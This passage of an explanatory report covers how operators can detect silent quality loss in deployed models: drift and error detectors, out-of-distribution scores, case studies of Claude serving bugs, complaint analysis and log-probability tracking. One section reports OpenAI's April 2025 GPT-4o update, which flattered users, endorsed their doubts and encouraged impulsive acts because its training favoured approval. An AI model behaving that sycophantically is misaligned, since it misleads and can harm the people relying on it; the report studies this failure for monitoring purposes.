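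These figures show D3M at its best. Nguyen and colleagues kept training it until they had ten runs that gave false alarms on fewer than 10% of normal batches, and counted only those runs. An operator could apply the same filter, since it needs only normal inputs. But the researchers also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected deterioration, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

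A test of whether D3M ignores harmless shifts used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals and a model that predicts death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 hardly got worse over the following years, and D3M seldom raised an alarm in that period, less often than the other methods tested. Another model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then given growing proportions of patients over 85. Its performance fell sharply, and every method detected the fall, so D3M's advantage over an ordinary drift test on this data was that it raised fewer unnecessary alarms.

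The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer to each input has not changed, which rules out the renamed spreadsheet function. If so, and if the family of models is rich enough to include the truth, a model that has got worse must disagree more than before with at least one alternative that fits the old data well, namely the truth. But disagreement can also rise when the model hasn't got worse, because alternatives can disagree with it about new inputs that it gets right. The paper gives a condition under which disagreement implies harm. Disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error allowed on the old data and κ is at least as large as the total variation distance between old and new inputs. But that distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, including disagreement between two models, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ and no real shift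 can meet the condition. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts therefore comes from the hospital experiment.

D3M can also miss harm. The alternatives drawn from the last layer mostly agreed with the deployed model, so Nguyen and colleagues made them more varied by picking each prediction at random according to the class probabilities. If the model gives one class a probability of 99%, nearly all the alternatives will predict that class, whether or not it is right. D3M could therefore miss a model that is confidently wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns more generally that agreement between models can rise under a shift even when their predictions are consistently wrong. If the deployed model was poor from the start, the alternatives may disagree with it as much on normal inputs as on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues show that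 the detection rate then falls to roughly the false-alarm rate.

### Learning to predict the model's errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan train a second model to predict the deployed model's errors. They then apply the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to these predictions instead of the true errors. Predicting errors can be easier than predicting answers. For example, one image classifier trained on photographs of celebrities does badly on men with blond hair, so an error predictor can predict many of its errors just by recognizing blond men.

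The error predictors in their experiments were weak, and typically explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use the predictor only to separate high errors from low ones. On past cases with known answers, they look for a threshold on the predicted error such that at most 20% of the cases above it are mistakes, meaning cases where the true error was low. Among the thresholds that qualify, they choose the one that catches the largest share of the high errors. After deployment, they track the share of inputs above the threshold, and rely on the inequality

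share of high errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake.

Nobody can measure the last term without labels, so they assume that it is no larger now than it was in the past cases.

Suppose a predictor of the office assistant's errors flagged 10% of requests in March. The assistant got most of these wrong, amounting to 8% of all requests, and the other 2% were flagged by mistake. In May the predictor flags 18%. If no more than 2% of all requests are flagged by mistake, the assistant is getting at least 16% wrong, compared with 13.35% in March. The actual test also allows for sampling error. A more sensitive version compares the 16% with the 8% of March's requests that were both flagged and wrong. It raises alarms earlier, but it can also raise one when the kinds of errors the predictor detects have increased and the total has not.

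The assumption fails if May's extra requests only look difficult, for example because they are long but have simple answers. The predictor also uses only the input, which is a more serious problem for an operator who suspects a fault. If an update breaks the formulas and people keep sending the same requests, the predictor will flag the same share as in March, and the alarm won't go off however bad the formulas are.

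Amoukou and colleagues first tested the method on data about house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed most or all of a group from the training data, then gradually brought it back. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they averaged the predicted errors instead of counting the high ones, the method detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. These shifts suited the method because the harm came from groups that a predictor could learn to recognize.

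Real shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state and Puerto Rico to predict from 2014 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to the other places and to later years. They report that the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts and about 2% of its alarms were false, while the averaging version detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. They counted any rise in error as harmful, however small, so many of the missed shifts may not have mattered much.

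### Scores for single inputs

An operator may also want to know which individual requests to send to a person. *Out-of-distribution detectors* give each input a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is *softmax confidence*, the highest probability that a classifier gives to any of its classes. A second is the *Mahalanobis distance*. It uses an input's features, which are the numbers in the network's last layer before the classification, and measures how far they lie from the average features of the nearest class:

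d²(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where e(x) are the input's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary together. *Density models* instead estimate how common an input is under the training distribution, and flag the rare ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different source. Softmax confidence measures how strongly a classifier favors one of its labels over the others. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence because the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs. A photograph of several objects gets low confidence, even though the training data contains many like it. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95%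 of normal images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of images from other sources.

The Mahalanobis distance has a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. The distance separated the dogs from the normal images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

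Density models fail for another reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x comes from another source are proportional to p(x | other source) / p(x | training source), and a density model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal inputs that follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign inputs that follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging the values least likely under the true curve for normal inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging the largest values gives 0.92, because the foreign inputs lie on one side. A density model centred far below zero would also flag the largest values first, so it would detect foreign inputs better here despite fitting the training data worse.

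Li and colleagues tried the usual remedies. In a test where the foreign images resembled the normal ones, no detector using features from a very large vision model could bring its error down to 5%. Training a classifier to be unsure about a set of outliers improved most detection scores, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class helped only if later unfamiliar inputs resembled the examples in that class.

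This argument rules out a detector that works for every kind of input, but some detectors do well on the kind they were designed for. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tested many detectors on five kinds of unusual image. The table gives the AUROC of three of these detectors with the same vision model.

| Unusual images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, all layers |
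|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Deliberate attacks on the model | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Computer-generated images | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Blur, noise, snow or brightness | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Several known objects at once | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

The detector that did best on blurred and noisy images did much worse than chance on images with several objects. Combining detectors raised the average over the five kinds from 0.78 for the best single detector to 0.84.

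### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would be a poor guide to a model's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that a monitor should aim to catch the inputs that the monitored model gets wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. They simulated a perfect detector using the known source of each image. In most of their tests with new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar images.

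The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses depends on how common those inputs are. Suppose a classifier gets 93.7% of familiar images right, and receives 10,000 familiar images and 100 images of objects it doesn't know. It will make 630 errors on the familiar images and 100 on the unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector would catch the 100 and miss the 630, or 86% of all the errors.

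A detector of unusual inputs would also reject many correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images by a factor of two, the model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one. The operator would do better to choose a monitor by how well it catches the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues found that monitors rank differently by this standard than by how well they detect unusual inputs. Since an updated model makes different errors, the operator has to test the monitor again after each update.

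### Tests on language models

It is hard to say which inputs are unusual for a large language model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on text from the whole web has blurred the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written stories with almost no typing errors, then adding typing errors to its inputs. This makes the experiment clean, but operators of commercial models cannot be as certain about what the training data contains.

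People monitoring a deployed model know roughly when its training data ends. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) notes that people often use a model on text written after that data was collected. In three large training collections, vocabulary, topics, grammar and meaning all changed systematically over time, and models did best on text from periods close to their training data. The paper proposes forecasting current accuracy from the trend in accuracy on older, dated test sets. Such a forecast can account for a model's gradual ageing but would not reveal a sudden fault.

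In their one language test, Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of its normal sentence pairs also accepted at least 95% of the pairs from a different collection, SNLI. This counts as a failure of out-of-distribution detection, but SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the model may well be answering many of the accepted pairs correctly.

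More recent monitors are designed to predict errors directly. *DRIFT* (2026) trains a detector on the internal activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether its answer will be factually wrong. The detector's AUROC was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 when it had only the question and was tested on a dataset it had not trained on.

*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) estimates accuracy for groups of requests instead of single answers. At each step of a reply, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). The method calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, from the 20 most likely tokens. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The method summarizes the entropies over the whole reply in figures such as the average and the maximum, and a small classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the answer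 is right. Averaging those probabilities over a group gives an estimate of the group's accuracy. Errors on single replies partly cancel in the average, so the estimate for a group can be good even when the classifier is poor at separating right replies from wrong ones.

The tests covered nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. After training on one easy and one very hard set of mathematics problems, the method estimated accuracy on eight other sets of science and mathematics questions with an average error of 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. It was less reliable on open-ended requests from real users. A language model scored the responses to prompts in 11 categories, and the estimates tracked those scores closely for four of the nine models, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Success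 on mathematics did not guarantee success on user prompts, since the smallest Ministral model had a correlation of 0.98 on mathematics and −0.22 on the user prompts. Before relying on the method, an operator would therefore need to check it against scored conversations between the deployed model and its users.

Changes to the served system can also distort the estimates. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that a new prompt, answer format or temperature (the setting that controls how random the replies are) can shift the entropies without changing what the model can do. They advise retraining the classifier whenever the serving configuration changes. An operator who suspects that a recent update broke something therefore can't rely on a classifier trained before the update.

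## Reading user complaints when evaluations look normal

Users see kinds of answers that nobody thought to test, so they may notice a decline before any monitor detects it. But their complaints are hard to interpret, because the people who complain are not a random sample, they seldom know what the operator has changed, and some will complain in any week even if the system works as well as ever. Operators also run *evaluations*, which are sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In three well-documented incidents, the evaluations looked normal or nearly normal even though the system had got worse.

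### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes these early reports as hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The company began investigating only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. It found three bugs that overlapped in time.

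| Bug | Began | Models | What users saw | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often several in a row | September 4 |
| Wrong server configuration | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code | By September 2 |
| Faulty choice of the next token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, perhaps some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | A prompt that worked once and then failed | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) |

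The routing bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the model that could process much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages probably went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted, while others saw nothing unusual. The bug affected a much smaller share of requests from customers who reached Claude through other companies. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

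The wrong configuration went to servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in a reply, so someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's first notice, which dates the problem with Opus 4.1 to the 56.5 hours ending early on August 28. Sonnet 4 had the same problem until September 2.

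The token-selection bug was much harder to diagnose. Claude's serving software chooses the next token at random from the most probable candidates, usually those that make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. The models are too large for one chip, so the ranking of candidates has to be coordinated across many. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token could be dropped altogether. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. That exposed a latent fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results when the chips processed requests in batches of certain sizes. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran just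 before or after the method and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic first saw the effect on Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back. It then found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug, and rolled that model back too. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, but rolled Sonnet 4 back as a precaution. On September 9, Anthropic's running incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed Sonnet 4 among the affected models. In the postmortem eight days later, Anthropic said only that the bug might have affected some Sonnet 4 requests.

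The routing bug lasted 30 days from introduction to first fix, and the wrong configuration lasted eight. The token-selection bug lasted nine or ten days on Haiku 3.5 and more than two weeks on Opus 3. Anthropic had checked its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, engineers' spot checks and a trial on a small group of users, but these did not show the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. In early August, the routing bug would also have sent only about eight of every 1,000 test questions on the live service to the wrong servers, so an evaluation score would have fallen by less than one point even if Claude had failed all eight.

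Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic's engineers have limited access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not read the answers people were complaining about. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the production servers. It also added a test for unexpected characters. The software developer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ, was struck that Anthropic seemed to have no unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code) and planned to rely on still more evaluations. Unit tests might well have caught the token-selection bug, but only if they had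 used the batch sizes that triggered it.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code had a similar period the following spring, caused by three changes to the harness rather than by a fault in the model's weights or the servers that ran it. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. The complaints were once again hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problem at first.

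| Change | In force | Whose work it affected | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default | A less intelligent assistant |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits that ran out early |
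| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Claude Code had used high effort with Opus 4.6 since February, and some users found the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic redesigned the setting to make it easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on April 7 the company reversed the decision. In this case the evaluations had shown a loss, but the company had misjudged how much users would mind it.

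The deletion bug came from a change meant to save time and money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see on later turns why it made each edit. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead it deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Each deletion also prevented the servers from reusing their stored copy of the conversation, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints about usage limits draining too fast. Someone sorting the complaints by symptom would probably have treated forgetfulness and billing as different problems.

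This bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even engineers who tried the public version missed it. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

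Anthropic added the word limits to the system prompt with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The instruction was to use at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a wider range of tests than before. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did 3% worse with the word limits, so Anthropic took the instruction out.

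Some users took their own measurements. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Session files are much better evidence than impressions because they record what the program did and when. A change in the tasks users gave Claude could explain part of this pattern, and Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic found.

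Other user evidence from the same weeks is weaker. One Reddit user said that the word limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and wrote a script to counteract five of the model's bad habits. The script addressed several habits at once and the user had no sessions without it to compare, so the improvement that followed isn't evidence of how much the word limits contributed, although InfoQ takes it as confirmation that they had done harm. Other users pointed out that Claude Code sometimes hands work to Haiku, a smaller model, and that this is visible only in the detailed logs. Anthropic's account doesn't mention these handoffs. A commenter added that people who use the tool interactively notice a drop in quality at once, whereas in an automated pipeline the damage may surface only several tasks later. If so, an operator who relies on complaints will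 be late to learn of problems affecting the customers who have automated the most.

After each fix, the remaining complaints needed a different explanation. For example, between April 10 and April 16, none of the three changes affected users who had installed the latest version. A new complaint from one of these users would have had another cause, perhaps the delegation to Haiku, a hard task or lingering distrust. Distrust was plausible by then, since some users told Fortune they had felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong.

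### A GPT-4o update that users liked in testing

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025 had passed a test on real users before its release. The new version was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results before launch were as follows:

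- The offline evaluations, which cover such things as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- In an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of other users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

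The testers were mostly worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on its metrics despite the testers' unease.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

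The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and ratings can favor agreeable answers. The A/B test also used these ratings as one of its measures, so a model that had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people would tend to do well in the test, even though the same habit made it a worse model.

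OpenAI recognized the problem in about three days, while Claude's routing bug took a month to recognize. OpenAI was watching for trouble after a launch, the update reached everyone within two days, and users saw broadly the same behavior. Claude's users reported different symptoms on different platforms, and many had no symptoms.

OpenAI has since said it will treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The testers were right to be uneasy this time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it does not say how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out well. Without that record, nobody can tell how many good releases OpenAI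 would delay if it always acted on testers' unease.

### Complaints about a model that had not changed

Late in 2023, many ChatGPT users complained on Reddit and OpenAI's own forum that GPT-4 had become lazy and less useful, and some suspected the company of shortening its answers to save computing costs, The Independent reported. Users complained particularly about code, which the model often left incomplete, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. On December 8 OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the laziness was not intentional. In a second post, which Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, the company added that the model had not somehow changed itself. It said that perhaps only some kinds of prompt gave worse results, and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice such a pattern.

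If OpenAI's account is right, going back to the late-November model would have changed nothing, because it was the same model. The users may still have been describing a real problem. The Decoder notes that GPT-4 Turbo, then the new version, had solved fewer problems in recent coding benchmarks and had often needed a second attempt. People who remembered an earlier GPT-4 may have been noticing a difference between versions, weeks after the switch. In *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*, Nagpaul (2024) reported in February that OpenAI's chief executive had said the problem should have eased, which suggests that the company also thought there was something to fix. The most likely explanation is that more and more people had run into a limit of the model and started to talk about it, though OpenAI never published an investigation comparable to Anthropic's.

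Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew a smaller wave of complaints in August 2024. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's reply that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that neither the model nor the inference pipeline had changed. This denial was broader than OpenAI's, which covered only the model. The difference matters because in March 2026 Anthropic could truthfully have said that Claude's weights were unchanged while Claude Code was getting worse. Even the broader denial did not cover the system prompt, and a finding of no widespread issues would not rule out a bug affecting 0.8% of requests. Still, no evidence has since emerged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was broken that month. Willison, a programmer who follows these models closely, wrote a year later that complaints of this kind often prove unfounded.

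### Counting complaints and finding where they cluster

The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, gives some idea of the usual level of complaints. It collects Reddit complaints from one week of August 2026. Users said that Perplexity had "gotten lazy", that some providers had weakened DeepSeek and that Claude had turned terse. Others were angry about usage limits on Codex, or felt that Google had abandoned the Gemini model they preferred. The blogger chose posts that fitted a theme, so they can't show how common such complaints are. But so many unrelated companies are unlikely to have all broken their models in the same week, and several of the complaints weren't about the quality of answers.

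The operator therefore needs to know how many complaints arrive in a normal week, and from whom. Suppose the office assistant from the earlier examples handles 100,000 requests a week, gets its usual 13.35% wrong, and receives one complaint for every hundred wrong answers. A routing bug then sends some requests to bad servers, where every answer is wrong. The table shows the expected number of complaints per week.

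| | Normal week | Week with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reaches 0.8% of requests: all complaints | 134 | 140 |
| Bug reaches 0.8% of requests: complaints about those servers | 1 | 8 |
| Bug reaches 16% of requests: all complaints | 134 | 272 |
| Bug reaches 16% of requests: complaints about those servers | 21 | 160 |

Chance alone would move the weekly total by about 12 either way, and more in practice, because people who read a complaint are more likely to write one. At 0.8%, the rise from 134 to 140 can't be distinguished from this variation. But if the assistant records which server produced each answer, the operator will see eight complaints about servers that normally attract one, which chance would produce about once in 60,000 weeks. If the operator searched a hundred such groups for an excess, the probability of finding one this large by chance rises to about one in 600, which is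 still low enough to justify checking those servers.

Complaint counts have to be relative to the number of requests, since the most popular platform will get the most complaints even when it works perfectly. In August 2025, complaints per request on each platform would probably have pointed to Anthropic's own service, because the routing bug hardly affected Bedrock or Vertex AI and the other two bugs did not affect them. In spring 2026, people who called Claude directly through the API should have had no more to complain about than usual, which would have suggested that the fault was in the harness.

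Complaints that cluster by subject are more ambiguous. They may come from a model limit, an input shift, a latent fault or a deliberate design choice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic screened prompts to its Claude Fable 5 model for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered the prompts that the screen caught. A biologist who complained about Fable 5 might have been right that the answers were poor, even if Opus 4.8 had written all of them, and an engineer looking for a fault would not have found one.

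### Matching complaints to the change log

A sudden rise in complaints is easier to explain if the operator keeps a dated list of every change to the served system. Judging by the incidents at Anthropic, the list must cover load balancing, server configuration, the code that picks tokens, default settings, the system prompt and the version of the program on the user's machine. A list of model releases alone would have included none of the causes, although the word limits were introduced on the same day as a new model.

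When the operator changes something nearly every day, a rise in complaints just after a change is weak evidence that the change caused it, because some change will precede any rise. The evidence is stronger if the complaints come only from users the change reached, and also if those users hadn't heard about it. OpenAI did not announce its GPT-4o update in advance, so expectation is a poor explanation for the feedback that weekend. Anthropic did tell people about the lower reasoning effort, which may have led some of them to judge the tool more harshly, although they were right that it had become less capable.

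Complaints can also lag well behind their cause. The routing bug began on August 5, but negative reports jumped 24 days later, after the load-balancing change had increased the share of misrouted requests. An operator who looked only at the changes of August 29 would have found the load-balancing change and could have missed the original bug. Reversing that change would have returned the share of misrouted requests to about 0.8%, and the number of complaints would have looked normal again.

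### Specific examples and how often to repeat them

The most useful complaints describe something that an unusual request or a user's disappointment couldn't easily explain. A Thai greeting in the answer to an ordinary English question immediately points to a fault, while "Claude feels dumber" could have almost any cause. A specific symptom is also easy to turn into an automatic check, as Anthropic did with unexpected characters. The company credited its users with much of the diagnosis in both incidents. In its account of the Claude Code problems, it thanked people who used the program's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. The command also lets engineers see a conversation that privacy rules might otherwise keep from them.

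*ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives several useful details. The writer, a paying customer, says the trouble began suddenly around August 31 or September 1, 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had previously taken visibly longer on complex requests than on simple ones, but the model now behaved like a faster, weaker substitute. OpenAI's support staff confirmed an outage at about that time and said it was over, yet the problems continued. From these details, an engineer could hypothesize that the service was still sending this account's requests to a fallback model, and could test this against the logs. The post alone can't establish the cause, because a user sees only how long a reply takes and how good it looks.

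An engineer who tries a reported prompt once and gets a good answer has learned very little. If a bug spoils 16% of requests at random, a single attempt will miss it 84% of the time, and the engineer needs 18 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If it spoils 0.8%, the engineer needs 373 attempts. With sticky routing, even that can be too few, because an engineer whose first request reaches a healthy server may stay on it for every attempt. The engineer must also use the same version of the program as the user, in the same state. To see the deletion bug in Claude Code, an engineer had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then resume it.

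## Testing the served system on fixed inputs

A probe set can show whether the system or its users have changed, which is unclear from complaints alone. The probe inputs stay the same, so if the outputs change by more than chance can explain, the served system has changed.

For a classifier, the check can be simple. A hospital could keep a few hundred old patient records, run them through its sepsis model every night and compare the new scores with the stored ones. The scores should match except for tiny rounding differences. The records have to enter the system where live records do, before any program has joined tables or filled in missing values. Otherwise the check would miss a fault like the failed database join that Leest and colleagues simulated.

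Language models need a statistical test, since an unchanged system can give two different replies to the same request.

### Why identical requests get different replies

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the serving software usually picks a token at random, choosing token i with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. At a low temperature the highest-scoring token nearly always wins, and at zero the software simply takes it.

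Identical requests can get different replies even at a temperature of zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give two reasons. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic for each one. Providers also tend to send successive requests to different chips. The resulting tiny differences in token scores can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed token can lead to a different answer.

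These differences matter most for agents, which work through many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests to check each fix. Within a single configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

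One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. It had mixed results on more than a third of the problems, so a probe task that passed yesterday and fails today is very weak evidence of a fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises measuring the spread in scores on one's own tasks before treating a difference of two or three points as real. An operator can do this by running the probe set repeatedly while the system is known to be healthy.

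### Tracking log probabilities

A reply contains only the tokens that the software happened to pick. Some services also return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These carry much more information, and Chauvin and colleagues use them to detect changes very cheaply:

1. Send the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output along with the log probabilities. Do this ten times.
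2. Later, do the same ten more times.
3. For each token that appears in any of the lists, average its log probability over each set of ten. If a list omits the token, use the lowest value in that list, since the token's own value can't be higher.
4. Calculate S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|, where n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's earlier and later averages.
5. Shuffle all 20 replies, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

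Suppose only two tokens appear, with averages of −0.50 and −1.20 last week and −0.62 and −1.14 today. Then S is (0.12 + 0.06)/2, or 0.09. If only three of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.09 or more, the p-value is 0.003 and the system has probably changed. The operator doesn't need to know how batching and hardware affect the numbers, because the random splits show how much S varies by chance.

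Retraining or quantizing a model usually alters nearly all its weights, and so its probabilities on nearly every prompt. This is why even the prompt "x" can reveal a change in, say, a model's knowledge of law. Longer prompts were only slightly better at detecting changes.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They trained some a little further, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. The table compares the method with two alternatives. The AUC, or AUROC, measures how well each method separates altered models from unaltered ones.

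| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap, so tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra test is its lower price. But tracking was also much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra test needed about one in 16. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that changes the weights far less than ordinary retraining does.

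The researchers then monitored 189 *endpoints* (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule, which compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The true number may be higher, because this rule would miss many of the subtle changes that the method could detect in the laboratory.

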